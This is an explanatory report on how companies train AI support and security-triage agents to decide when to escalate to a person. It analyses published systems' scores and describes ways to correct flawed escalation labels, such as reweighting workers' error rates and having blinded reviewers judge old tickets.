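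On a support desk, staff might escalate a complicated refund calculation that the agent would get right. They would have no reason to escalate a blurry photograph of a receipt that they can read at a glance, even though the agent may misread it. The agent would learn from these records to escalate the calculation and read the photograph itself.

Questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found them generally more accurate on puzzles that more people solved. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts got wrong. Models can also miss questions that most people get right. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while the older model GPT-4o often answered "torch".

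*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models were more alike in everyday reasoning, where changing a single word could make both fail in similar ways. None of these studies used support tickets, so a company would have to measure the overlap for its own agent.

### The ten thousand tickets with an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent replaces the first-line staff and would get 800 of the 10,000 tickets wrong, fewer than the staff's 1,000. Of those 800 tickets, 300 are among the 1,000 that are hard for people. The agent copies the staff's escalation rates, 60% for the tickets that are hard for people and 10% for the others. Assume that within each group, the agent is no more likely to escalate the tickets it would get wrong than the ones it would get right.

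The agent escalates 1,500 tickets, as the staff did, but catches only 180 + 50 = 230 of its own 800 errors. The other 570 errors cost 114,000 and the reviews cost 30,000, for a total of 144,000. Never escalating would cost 160,000, and escalating only the 800 tickets that need it would cost 16,000. Copying the staff therefore achieves 11% of the possible savings, whereas the same escalation rates achieved half of them when people handled the tickets.

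The result depends heavily on how many of the agent's errors fall on tickets that are also hard for people:

| Agent's errors that are also hard for people | Errors caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 800 (no relationship) | 120 | 166,000 |
| 300 of 800 | 230 | 144,000 |
| 550 of 800 | 355 | 119,000 |
| 800 of 800 | 480 | 94,000 |

If the overlap is below 140, copying the staff is worse than never escalating. The overlap can change when the company switches to a new model, even if the staff and the tickets stay the same.

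In this example, the mismatch in skill between the staff and the agent costs over four times as much as the staff's mistakes, so correcting those mistakes would leave most of the extra cost in place. Suppose the company removed every error from the log, so that the agent learned to escalate exactly the 1,000 tickets that are hard for people. The agent would catch 300 of its own errors and miss 500, at a cost of 120,000. That is 24,000 less than with the original log but still 104,000 more than with perfect escalation.

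### Escalations that still transfer

Some escalations don't depend on the first-line worker's skill. A clerk may escalate because they lack authority, a written rule requires it, the customer asks, or they need information they can't look up, such as whether a parcel is still in the warehouse. These reasons apply equally to an AI agent with the same permissions and access as the staff had, so records of these escalations remain useful for such an agent.

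If the company has a written rule for when to escalate, it should program that rule directly instead of having the agent learn it from examples. If staff sent 98% of large refunds for approval, an imitation model could learn to skip approval for the other 2%, while a simple check on the amount would send every large refund for approval.

The log is more useful for finding rules that nobody wrote down. Staff may send every complaint from one large client to the same account manager because the contract requires it. A near-100% escalation rate across all workers suggests such a rule, but it could also come from a shared mistake, like escalating every ticket that mentions a lawyer. A manager who knows the reason should confirm the rule before the agent follows it.

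## Results from support desks that trained on their records

IBM, ByteDance, Intercom and Microsoft have published results for models that help decide which cases need a person's attention. Most of the reported scores are high, but they only measure how often a model agreed with the labels in its test data. First-line staff rarely made those labels, and we need to know who did to judge whether the model's decisions were good.

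### Customers who complained to management

IBM asked researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada for help because customers were escalating more and more of their support tickets. The results appear in a master's thesis, Montgomery's *Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering* (2017), and in a conference paper, *What do Support Analysts Know about Their Customers* (Montgomery and Damian, 2017). In IBM's records, escalation was a customer's decision rather than a worker's. A customer who was unhappy with progress on a ticket could complain to management, and IBM would then assign more people to it.

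The researchers asked nine support analysts how they could tell that a customer was about to escalate. They turned the answers into 13 measurements, such as how long the customer had waited for a first reply, how often the customer had raised the ticket's severity, and how many earlier tickets the customer had escalated. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on about 2.57 million tickets. Customers had escalated 10,199 of these, or about one in 250.

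The model flagged 493,387 tickets, including 8,153 that customers escalated. It flagged 79.9% of all escalated tickets (its recall), and staff looking for tickets at risk would have 81% fewer to check. But customers escalated only 1.65% of the flagged tickets (its precision), so staff would have to read about 60 to find one escalated ticket.

At the 10,000-ticket support desk's costs, reviews pay for themselves only if at least 10% of them prevent an error, so checking IBM's flagged tickets would lose money. Checking could still have been worthwhile at IBM, where a quick look at a ticket costs little and an escalation takes up the time of managers and senior engineers. But the check would also have to stop the customer from escalating, which the researchers didn't measure. In a four-week trial at one IBM site, the model's risk scores made the daily ticket meetings more efficient, but the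 researchers left open whether this saved money.

The label had another problem: when a customer escalated one ticket, IBM commonly marked all of that customer's tickets as escalated. The researchers discovered this when they reviewed ten memorable escalations with IBM staff. The model had rated three of the ten as low risk. The researchers call the ticket that caused the complaint a "cause" and the others "cascades". A customer with one serious fault and 20 routine questions could therefore add 21 escalated tickets to the records.

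A model trained on these records learns to treat routine questions as dangerous if they come from customers who complain. The test also penalizes it for correctly rating a cascade ticket as low risk. But the random split between training and test data may have raised the model's score, because tickets from the same cascade could end up in both.

To check how much this mattered, Montgomery and Damian repeated the test using only the roughly 3,500 escalations that involved a single ticket. Recall fell to 74.5%, while the reduction in tickets to check rose slightly, to 82.9%. They concluded that the cascades had made a negligible difference, and the modest drop in recall mostly supports that conclusion.

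Even with the cascades removed, the label still records the customer's decision to complain. A ticket counts as a success if the customer accepts a wrong answer, and as a failure if an impatient customer complains about good service. Five of the ten tickets got a high risk score early, apparently because each came from a customer with more than 200 closed tickets. An AI agent trained on this label would give extra help to the customers most likely to complain, who aren't necessarily the ones it is most likely to fail.

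### Specialists who voted on the system's own escalations

*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to escalate tickets on Volcano Engine, the cloud platform of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The system rereads a support worker's chat with a customer after each new message. It sorts the ticket into a category such as system failure, customer complaint or loss of assets, or into "Others", which means no escalation. When it escalates a ticket, it alerts the specialists responsible for that category.

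The alert has buttons for approving or rejecting the escalation and a link to the chat. If specialists join the chat without voting, TickIt counts this as approval. This is a weak signal, since a specialist may have to open the chat to find out that it didn't need a specialist.

Between August and December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012. Specialists voted on 472 of the escalations and approved about 81% of those. ByteDance used the votes from the first three months to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of the task. For approved escalations, the examples contained the model's own reasoning. For rejected ones, the developers gave the model the right category and had it write new reasoning that led to that category.

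Fine-tuning raised recall from 82.1% to 91.2% and left precision almost unchanged, at about 82%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, rose from 0.819 to 0.862. This was the best result among the methods Liu and colleagues compared.

However, the test set consisted of 160 tickets from November and December that TickIt had already escalated and specialists had voted on. A system that escalated all 160 would have 100% recall. If specialists approved 81% of them, the same share as in the full set of votes, its precision would be 81% and its F1 score about 0.895, higher than the fine-tuned model's.

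The same assumption allows a rough reconstruction of what each version did with the 160 tickets.

| | Approved tickets it would escalate (of about 130) | Rejected tickets it would escalate (of about 30) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 107 | 24 | 0.82 |
| After fine-tuning | 119 | 26 | 0.86 |
| Escalating everything | 130 | 30 | 0.90 |

Before fine-tuning, the model did not escalate 29 tickets, of which specialists had approved 23. After fine-tuning, it escalated 14 more, 12 of them approved. Picking 14 of those 29 at random would have added about 11 approved tickets. On this reconstruction, fine-tuning made the model escalate more often but hardly improved its choice of tickets.

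Escalating everything has the higher F1 score only if approved tickets make up more than about 76% of the test set, and Liu and colleagues don't report that share. With 160 tickets, chance could move the share by 6 percentage points in either direction, so it could be slightly below 76%. The ticket counts are also approximate. Some reported recalls differ by less than one ticket would change them, so they are probably averages over several runs.

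The way ByteDance collected the test tickets also favours its own models. During those two months, the original and fine-tuned versions ran side by side, and a ticket went to a specialist if either version escalated it. Liu and colleagues also tested other language models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, on these tickets. If both ByteDance versions missed a serious problem that Llama would have caught, the ticket wasn't in the test set, so it couldn't improve Llama's score.

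More importantly, the test didn't cover the 18,054 tickets that TickIt didn't escalate, so it didn't measure recall. If the 81% approval rate held for all 2,012 escalations, about 1,630 of them were right. If 1% of the other tickets also needed a specialist, TickIt missed about 180 and its recall was 90%. If 5% did, it missed about 900 and its recall was 64%.

ByteDance may have had some of the missing evidence, because its staff continued to escalate tickets by hand. The tickets that staff escalated and TickIt didn't might show what TickIt missed, but Liu and colleagues use the manual escalations only to compare speed. The average time to fix a problem was 39% shorter for tickets that TickIt escalated than for those that staff escalated. That may be because TickIt reacts sooner, or because staff were left with the tickets whose seriousness was hard to recognise from the text.

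TickIt treats related tickets in the opposite way to IBM. When several customers report the same fault, it sends one alert and links the other tickets to it. About 15% of the labelled escalations were such duplicates. A company that trains on such a log should count the linked tickets as escalated too, because each would have led to an alert if it had arrived first.

### A language model as the teacher

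Intercom, which sells customer support software, has an AI agent called Fin. Yarullin's *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (2025) explains how the company trained a separate model to decide when Fin should escalate to a person. The model reads the conversation and any rules that the business using Fin has written, such as escalating immediately if a customer is angry about billing. It then chooses to escalate, offer to escalate, or let Fin answer.

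Intercom originally used a large language model to decide whether to escalate. To make the decision faster, it trained smaller models on 100,000 examples that the large model had labelled, and they reached 97% accuracy. The next version, which handled only English conversations without written rules, reached 98%. The final model learned from 4 million examples and made the right escalation decision 97.4% of the time on Intercom's evaluation data.

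Yarullin doesn't say who labelled the 4 million examples, but describes the large model as the smaller one's "teacher", so the large model probably produced many of the labels. In that case, 97.4% would mostly measure how often the two models agree. If the large model regularly misses some kind of problem, the smaller one can miss it too without lowering its score. Yarullin reports that the smaller model often made better decisions than its teacher. This is plausible, since Goldberg's models of psychologists also outperformed the people they copied, but agreement with the teacher can't show it.

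Intercom advertises an accuracy above 98%, but this applies only to the 90% of cases that the smaller model handles. The other 10%, mostly very long or complex conversations, still go to a large language model. Fin's product page gives the 98% figure without mentioning this split.

Even with a correct accuracy figure, we could tell little about missed escalations without knowing how common escalations are. If 5% of conversations need a person, a model with 98% accuracy could miss 40% of those.

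Intercom also ran an A/B test comparing the new model with the old one. The new model decided half a second faster, the cost per resolved conversation fell by about 3%, and the share of conversations that Fin resolved rose significantly. This is better evidence than accuracy, because it doesn't rely on the teacher's labels. But Fin can also resolve more conversations by escalating fewer of them, and some customers who leave without complaining may have got a wrong answer. Resolutions that Intercom counts as confirmed also rose, which is more reassuring.

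Three-quarters of Fin's conversations now have written rules for escalation, which reduces what the model has to learn from examples. Rules can also prevent escalation, and Intercom's *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (2026) announced that Fin would follow such rules more reliably. When a conversation has written rules, a correct decision is largely the one the business asked for, whether or not it has the lowest cost under the cost rule.

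Some companies don't train on past escalations. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a customer service agent's model can suggest a handoff, but fixed rules determine whether it happens, based on a running count of things like earlier requests for a person. NatWest, a British bank, relies on written instructions for an agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. According to *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the bank used its records for testing instead. It built simulated customers from about 3,000 old cases and telephone transcripts, and the agent sorted their reports more accurately than the bank's old phone menu.

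NatWest's agent also has to recognise when to pass a customer to a person, such as when the customer seems vulnerable. Its precision and recall were above 90% in each of the main handoff situations. The bank measured this with a prepared set of trigger phrases, so the result shows that the agent detects the signs its testers thought of, but real customers may show distress in other ways.

### Experts who read the chats

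Researchers predicting when a chatbot should hand over to a person have avoided transfer records. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) collected 7,500 chats about clothing and makeup from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, for *Time to Transfer*. Five experts marked every message at which the chatbot should have handed over. They looked for customers who asked for a person, got an unsatisfactory answer or became upset, and for messages that repeated earlier ones. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.9 out of 1.

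One of the chats shows how these labels differ from a log of transfers. A customer asked about a special offer, and the chatbot replied with a long text about various promotions. The experts marked this reply, the seventh message, as a point to hand the chat over to a person. A person joined only after the twelfth message, when the customer asked whether a human was there. A model trained on the actual transfer would learn to wait for the customer to ask.

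However, the experts marked at least one message in 93% of the chats, so a chatbot that handed over at the first marked message would pass nearly every conversation to a person. The labels show where the chatbot disappointed someone, but not whether the problem was worth a specialist's time.

Experts who read only the chat can also miss that a polite, relevant answer is wrong. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a clear but wrong answer about bereavement fares, and he had no reason to object at the time. Someone reading that chat without the airline's policy would probably have marked the reply as normal.

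The best model reached an F1 score of 0.67 on the clothing chats and 0.69 on the makeup chats, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier method on each. These scores are lower than TickIt's, but the task was harder because the model had to find the exact messages the experts had marked. The researchers argue that requiring an exact match is too strict and propose a score that gives partial credit for a handover a few messages early or late. A follow-up, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2021), trained one model to predict both handovers and customer satisfaction, since each can help predict the other.

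### Security analysts' verdicts

Computer security is the closest parallel to training on first-line staff's decisions. In large organisations, monitoring software produces far more alerts about possible attacks than security teams can investigate, so analysts, often junior ones, close the harmless alerts and pass on the rest.

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a model that Microsoft trained on the verdicts of its customers' analysts. Analysts grade each incident, a group of related alerts, as a true positive (a real attack), a false positive (a false alarm) or a benign positive (roughly, something worth knowing about that isn't an attack). The model, another random forest, predicts the grade. Across 12 regions, it averaged 87% precision and 86% recall.

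The model is worse at recognising attacks than these averages suggest. In the region that Freitas and Gharib examine in detail, analysts had graded 1,149 of the test incidents as attacks. The model graded 170 of these as benign positives and 50 as false alarms, so it missed 19% of the attacks. Freitas and Gharib give a lower error rate of 2.4% because they count these errors as a share of all 9,160 test incidents, most of which were not attacks. The miss rate may be lower in practice, because Microsoft shows customers a recommendation only when the model's confidence is high enough for it to be right 90% of the time, which leaves 59% of incidents without a recommendation.

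The labels are also uncertain. About 81% of the model's errors involved the benign positive grade, which has no standard definition, so analysts use it differently even within one team. Microsoft also left out ungraded incidents, and Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that this biases the training data because analysts don't grade every type of incident. If an analyst mistook an attack for a false alarm, the model trained on it as a false alarm.

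A model that disagrees with an analyst isn't always wrong. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafts tickets for a security team. The assistant and the analysts agreed on 72 tickets and disagreed on seven. In all seven, the assistant reported malicious activity and the analyst closed the ticket as benign, but only one was clearly the assistant's error. In some of the others, the system had already blocked the suspicious traffic, and the analysts saw no reason to call it malicious. A test that treated the analysts' verdicts as correct would have counted all seven as the assistant's errors.

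Closing an alert is riskier than escalating it because nobody may look at it again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) therefore instructs its language model to close an alert only if there is evidence that the activity was harmless or if the alert itself contains nothing suspicious. The model may not close an alert just because it found no other signs of an attack.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) comes closest to imitating first-line staff. Its labels are analysts' everyday decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts at a large company. A language model reads 100 past alerts with these decisions and writes instructions for handling new ones. It then tests the instructions and uses its mistakes to revise them. The system accepts only instructions that escalate every past alert the analysts escalated, and it picks the most accurate set among those. If no set passes,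 people continue to handle all the alerts.

The researchers tested the instructions on later alerts of four types, 150 of each. The last column is calculated from their reported accuracy and recall.

| Type of alert | Alerts that analysts escalated | Share of these that REFINE escalated | Share of harmless alerts that REFINE closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 81% | 76% |
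| Theft of login credentials | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

For three types of alert, REFINE missed no escalated alerts and still saved the analysts some work. But two of these perfect scores come from only five and 19 escalated alerts, so the true miss rates could be as high as 45% and 15%. For suspicious programs, the instructions caught all 40 escalated alerts in the earlier data but missed about 12 of the 60 later ones. Good results on old records therefore don't guarantee good results on new cases, even at the same company.

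Chen and colleagues say that their labels reflect the company's own priorities and tolerance for risk, not "a universal ground truth". If the analysts had dismissed a real attack, REFINE would get credit for dismissing it too. After release, people check a sample of the alerts that REFINE has closed, which could expose such errors, and a single miss triggers a new round of learning. But the new round also learns from analysts' recent decisions, so REFINE can repeat any mistake that most of them share.

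### What each label leaves out

The systems' scores can't be ranked against each other, because each measures agreement with a different label.

| System | Who made the label | What it measures | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Customers, and staff who copied the label to other tickets | Whether a customer complained to management | Wrong answers that customers accepted |
| Taobao chats | Five experts who read the chats | Whether the chatbot visibly failed | Wrong answers that sounded right |
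| Microsoft | Customers' security analysts | The analysts' verdict on an incident | Attacks that analysts dismissed or never graded |
| TickIt | Specialists who received the alerts | Whether they approved of an escalation | Needed escalations that TickIt didn't make |
| Fin | A large language model in early versions, and probably in the final one | Whether that model would escalate | Mistakes that both models make |
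| REFINE | Security analysts at one company | Whether they escalated an alert | Attacks that the analysts dismissed |

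## Correcting the labels before training

None of these labels records whether a case needed escalation, but a company can keep the text of its old tickets and correct the labels. Some corrections use only what the log already contains and cost little. The most expensive one requires paying specialists to judge old tickets again.

### Sorting escalations by reason

Escalations that follow from a written rule, a spending limit or a customer's request are weak evidence of how hard the ticket was, so a model shouldn't learn to judge difficulty from them. Many are easy to find by searching for refunds above the clerk's limit or customers' requests to speak to someone else. For the rest, a language model can read the clerk's note to the specialist and suggest why the clerk escalated, and a person can check a few hundred of its answers.

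Deleting only the escalated tickets would make the log worse. Suppose staff sent 490 of 500 large refunds for approval and forgot the other ten. If the company deletes the 490, the only large refunds left are the ten that nobody escalated, and the model learns that large refunds are safe. The company should remove all 500 and program the refund limit as a rule. Copied labels, like those on IBM's cascade tickets, are easier to correct because the company can delete the label and keep the ticket.

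Tickets escalated at the customer's request need more careful sorting. Some customers ask for a person out of habit, before the clerk has replied, and the company can drop those tickets from the training data. Others ask after two wrong answers, and their tickets probably did need a specialist.

Recording reasons at the time is more reliable than guessing them from old notes. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, the plan for a study at seven centres, has triage experts watch routine triage and note the correct priority and the reason for any mistake.

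Sorting removes the effects of procedure and customer habit, but not errors of judgement. A clerk who escalated out of fear rarely says so in the note, and the 400 missed escalations at the 10,000-ticket desk have no note.

### Adjusting for individual workers

If two clerks receive similar tickets and one escalates 8% and the other 25%, they may simply have different thresholds. Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025), in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses’ thresholds*, had 21 nurses at Venice's emergency call centre listen to 15 recorded calls and decide whether each needed an urgent response. They then estimated how serious a call had to seem before each nurse would judge it urgent. One nurse's agreement with two experts, allowing for chance, was 0.35 out of 1, but it rose to 0.73 after the researchers corrected for the nurse's high threshold.

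The correction did not work for the five nurses who agreed least with the experts. Their thresholds were already close to the ideal, so their problem was how they judged the calls. For the other nurses, part of the improvement comes from the method's starting assumption that each nurse sees a call roughly as the experts do.

A high escalation rate can also reflect poor judgement rather than caution. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* finds that radiologists differ widely in how often they diagnose pneumonia, and attributes much of the difference to skill. Chan reports in *Selection with Skills*, an earlier version of the study, that radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often also miss more cases. If they differed only in caution, they would miss fewer. Adjusting every clerk's escalation rate to the average would therefore leave some clerks' worst mistakes uncorrected.

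A better correction estimates two error rates for each clerk, one for missed escalations and one for unneeded ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this without knowing the right answers. Suppose 10% of tickets need escalation, and two clerks have these habits:

| | Nervous clerk | Reluctant clerk |
|---|---|---|
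| Escalates tickets that need it | 90% | 50% |
| Escalates other tickets | 30% | 1% |
| Chance that a ticket needed it, if this clerk escalated | 25% | 85% |
| Chance that a ticket needed it, if this clerk kept it | 2% | 5% |

The reluctant clerk's escalations are much stronger evidence. When several clerks judge the same ticket, the chance that it needed escalation is

πN / (πN + (1 − π)U),

where π is the share of all tickets that need escalation. N is the product of each clerk's chance of making the decision they made if the ticket needed escalation, and U is the same product if it didn't. If only the nervous clerk escalates, the result is 14%. If only the reluctant clerk does, it is 44%, although a simple vote would be tied both times.

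To find the error rates, the method starts with the majority vote on each ticket as a provisional answer and counts how often each clerk departs from it. It uses those rates to recalculate the answers, then uses the new answers to recalculate the rates, and repeats until the results barely change. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) applied a version of the method to Dawid and Skene's original data, in which five anaesthetists had rated the health of 45 patients before surgery. It left real doubt about only five patients. On dental X-rays, it showed that four dentists were better at recognising healthy teeth than decay, while a fifth was better at recognising decay.

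*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting on simulated votes. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the labels. The advantage grew to 9 to 11 points when the simulated people missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as the support staff do. But the simulated people made their mistakes independently, as the method assumes, while real colleagues often make the same mistakes. If four of five clerks mistake tax disputes for billing questions, the method will overestimate how often the fifth escalates unnecessarily.

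An ordinary log also has only one decision per ticket. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, 2017) point out that the method would take each decision as the provisional answer, and so rate every worker as perfect. They instead train a model on everyone's decisions and use its predictions as the provisional answers. A worker who chooses at random disagrees with the model more often than a careful one, so the next round of training gives that worker's labels less weight.

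This version assumes that workers receive cases at random, so a night clerk who gets all the strange tickets could look unreliable. A company can avoid this by giving several clerks the same few hundred old tickets, but neither version corrects a mistake that most clerks share.

### Trusting staff only where they would agree

The next correction labels some tickets with staff decisions and the rest with outcomes, such as complaints. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed it for a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The county gives them a model's estimate of the chance that an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. But many children at risk need help other than removal, so a model trained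 only on removals can overlook them.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions, and select the cases where it gives one decision a probability above 95%.
2. Check that these predictions don't depend on one or two people. For each worker, calculate how much a prediction would change if that worker's past cases counted slightly more. Keep the case if nobody has a noticeable effect, or if the influence is spread over several workers and mostly points the same way.
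3. Label the remaining cases with the workers' decision, and all other cases with the observed outcome.
4. Train the final model on these mixed labels.

The second step matters because people are not assigned to shifts at random. If one person handles nearly all the weekend calls, a model can predict that person's decisions with confidence even if no colleague would agree with those decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a risk model. The outcome was removal from home within two years. They also tested the models on two outcomes not used in training: whether the social worker found the report justified, and whether the family was offered services. A model trained on removals ranked removal cases well but did poorly on the other two outcomes, while a model that imitated the workers did well on those two but poorly on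 removals. Training on the mixed labels gave considerably better results on the two additional outcomes than training on removals alone, with about the same accuracy on removals.

This is good evidence that the workers knew something that was not reflected in the outcome. But the test covered only calls that led to an investigation. If workers consistently dismissed a type of call, those calls are labeled safe in the mixed labels, with no outcome to check that against.

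The method can fail when every expert shares the same bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues used emergency department data to simulate 20 triage experts who were unreliable on one group of patients and very accurate on the rest. They measured how often each model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't. Models trained on the mixed labels did so 86% of the time, compared with 80% for models trained on outcomes alone and between 43% and 55% for models trained to imitate the experts. The mixed labels still did slightly better than outcomes alone when half of the experts turned away every woman. When all of them did, the result for the mixed labels fell to 60%, compared with 80% for outcomes alone.

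A log of decisions can't reveal a mistake that the experts share, so De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the mixed labels greatly change how often the model selects people from a particular group. In the simulation where every expert was biased, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the milder cases. This check gives a useful warning, but only for groups that someone thought to examine.

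At the 10,000-ticket desk, the method's results depend on the kind of error the clerks make. If they are merely inconsistent, no decision reaches 95%, so the method relies entirely on outcomes, even though imitating the clerks would have worked well. If they all make the same mistakes, every decision reaches 95%. Then, if 120 of the 400 missed escalations led to complaints, the method would replace that evidence with the staff's decision to keep the ticket.

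De-Arteaga and colleagues allow a one-sided version that would prevent this by using staff decisions only where staff consistently escalate. That version would keep the 120 complaints, but it would also keep the 900 unneeded escalations.

### Asking independent reviewers

Only someone who knows the right answer can correct a mistake that all the staff share. An adjudicated label is a later judgement by independent reviewers on whether a case needed escalation. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that a support desk could copy. Three senior emergency physicians in Lille each read the transcripts of 657 triage interviews, along with the patients' vital signs, age and sex. They did not see the nurse's decision, the models' predictions or anything that happened after triage.

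Hiding the outcome from reviewers makes a large difference to their ratings. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care in written cases with randomly chosen endings. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% rated the care as adequate when they didn't know the outcome, 88% when it was good, and 44% when it was bad. The ending significantly affected ratings in three of the four cases, the exception being a headache case with excellent care. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored the same diagnostic decisions 6.3 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.3 after a bad one.

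As in the audit, reviewers should judge whether the ticket needed a specialist, not whether the clerk was at fault. But changing the question doesn't remove hindsight bias. Plaum and colleagues also asked doctors how likely a bad outcome had been. For the abdominal pain case, doctors who knew it had ended badly estimated 32%, compared with 15% for those who didn't know the outcome.

The company should therefore cut each ticket off at the moment of the clerk's decision and remove the clerk's name and the transfer flag. Each reviewer then decides alone whether a specialist's help was worth its cost at that point. Having reviewers also write down the correct answer lets the company check a new AI agent's answers against it without paying for another review.

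### How far reviewers agree

The Lille physicians' agreement was 0.72. They disagreed on 155 of the 657 cases (24%) and settled these by discussion and majority vote. Agreement is higher on standardised cases. In *Comparison of three emergency department triage systems among Thai medical students*, panels of three physicians rated 150 standardised patient cards, and no physician was more than one triage level away from the other two.

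Agreement can also be much lower. *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* reports agreement of only 0.22 between two ophthalmologists who used narrow urgency categories. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians scored triage advice from 1 to 6. They gave the same score 17.5% of the time, but were within one point 92.5% of the time.

Two scores within one point of each other still lead to different decisions if the threshold for escalating falls between them. Merging the levels into two categories doesn't necessarily improve agreement. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, which used 30 written cases to test a triage scale for use before patients reach hospital, found that agreement fell from 0.60 to 0.47 when it combined four levels into high and low.

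A company should keep every reviewer's verdict, because a single final label doesn't show which cases were borderline. In the Venice study, 15 of the 21 nurses disagreed with the experts about one call even after the correction for thresholds. The experts had rated that call 5 out of 10, just below the cut-off for an urgent response, so counting those 15 answers as plain errors would be misleading.

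If two of three reviewers would escalate a ticket, the model can train on a label of 0.67 instead of 1. That number measures agreement, not the chance of a wrong answer, so it doesn't belong in the cost rule. For example, all three reviewers may want to escalate a ticket with a 15% risk of error. When labels have to be yes or no, a simple check is to repeat the analysis with tied votes resolved the other way. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* first resolved ties towards the more urgent category, and its results changed little when it reversed that choice.

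Reviewers can be wrong even when they all agree. Specialists trained by the same company may share an outdated reading of a refund rule, and none of them know what a clerk heard on the phone but didn't write down. Including reviewers from another team reduces the first problem but not the second.

### Choosing which tickets to review

Adjudicated labels cost too much for the whole log, and a random sample contains few of the mistakes that most need correcting. Of 1,500 randomly chosen tickets at the example desk, only about 60 would be missed escalations. The desk can find more than twice as many by using the quick checks from the audit, such as complaints and reopened cases, to divide up the tickets it kept:

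| Group | Tickets in the log | Reviewed | Needed escalations found | Weight of each in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,500 | 500 | 200 | 3 |
| Kept and flagged by the checks | 1,000 | 500 | 125 | 2 |
| Kept and not flagged | 7,500 | 500 | 10 | 15 |

The weights make each group count according to its true size. With one reviewer per ticket, this costs 30,000. Khetan and colleagues found that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer several times, if the labellers are accurate enough. That holds less well for the unflagged tickets, because if reviewers wrongly mark 3% of well-handled tickets as misses, they will add about 15 false misses to the 10 real ones. A second reviewer should check every miss reported in that group.

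### Labels from language models

A language model could label the entire log for far less money, but it may be less accurate on tickets cut off at the moment of decision than on finished records. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models growing portions of nurse-patient conversations and asked for a triage level at five points. The best model's agreement with the correct levels was 0.295, while three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929. All six models did better on completed records. Giving a model the whole ticket would therefore probably raise its score, but it would also let the model use the later messages that reviewers must not see.

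Using several models may not solve this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends combining models' labels with Dawid and Skene's method when each model has its own biases. But Srirag and colleagues found that the models agreed with each other more than with the correct levels, and tended to choose the middle of the scale. The method would treat much of that agreement as evidence that the models were right. A company should compare a model's labels with adjudicated ones on several hundred cut-off tickets, including missed escalations, before using the model to label the rest.

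## Using records of people taking over from AI agents

Even perfectly corrected labels show which tickets were hard for the staff, not which are hard for the AI agent. A company that already runs an agent under human supervision can collect a more direct record by logging takeovers, in which a person stops or replaces the agent during a task. The log contains the agent's own work up to the point where someone thought it was failing.

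If the agent misreads photographs of receipts, supervisors will take over chats that include them. When the company switches to a new model, new takeovers will reflect the new model's weaknesses. But once a person has replaced the agent, nobody can tell whether it would have corrected itself in the next message. The records also help only if supervisors notice when the agent is failing.

### The Alibaba experiment

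*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The agent took only standardised requests, which made up about 6% of chats, and the supervising workers handled the rest.

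One program checked the agent's chats for requests it couldn't handle, and another checked for signs of frustration. Either could escalate the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over without an alert.

Alibaba assigned the workers at random, so the overall comparison is reliable. On the standardised requests, chats became about 15% shorter, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. Ratings for the workers' other chats rose slightly, by 0.09, apparently because workers switched away from them less often.

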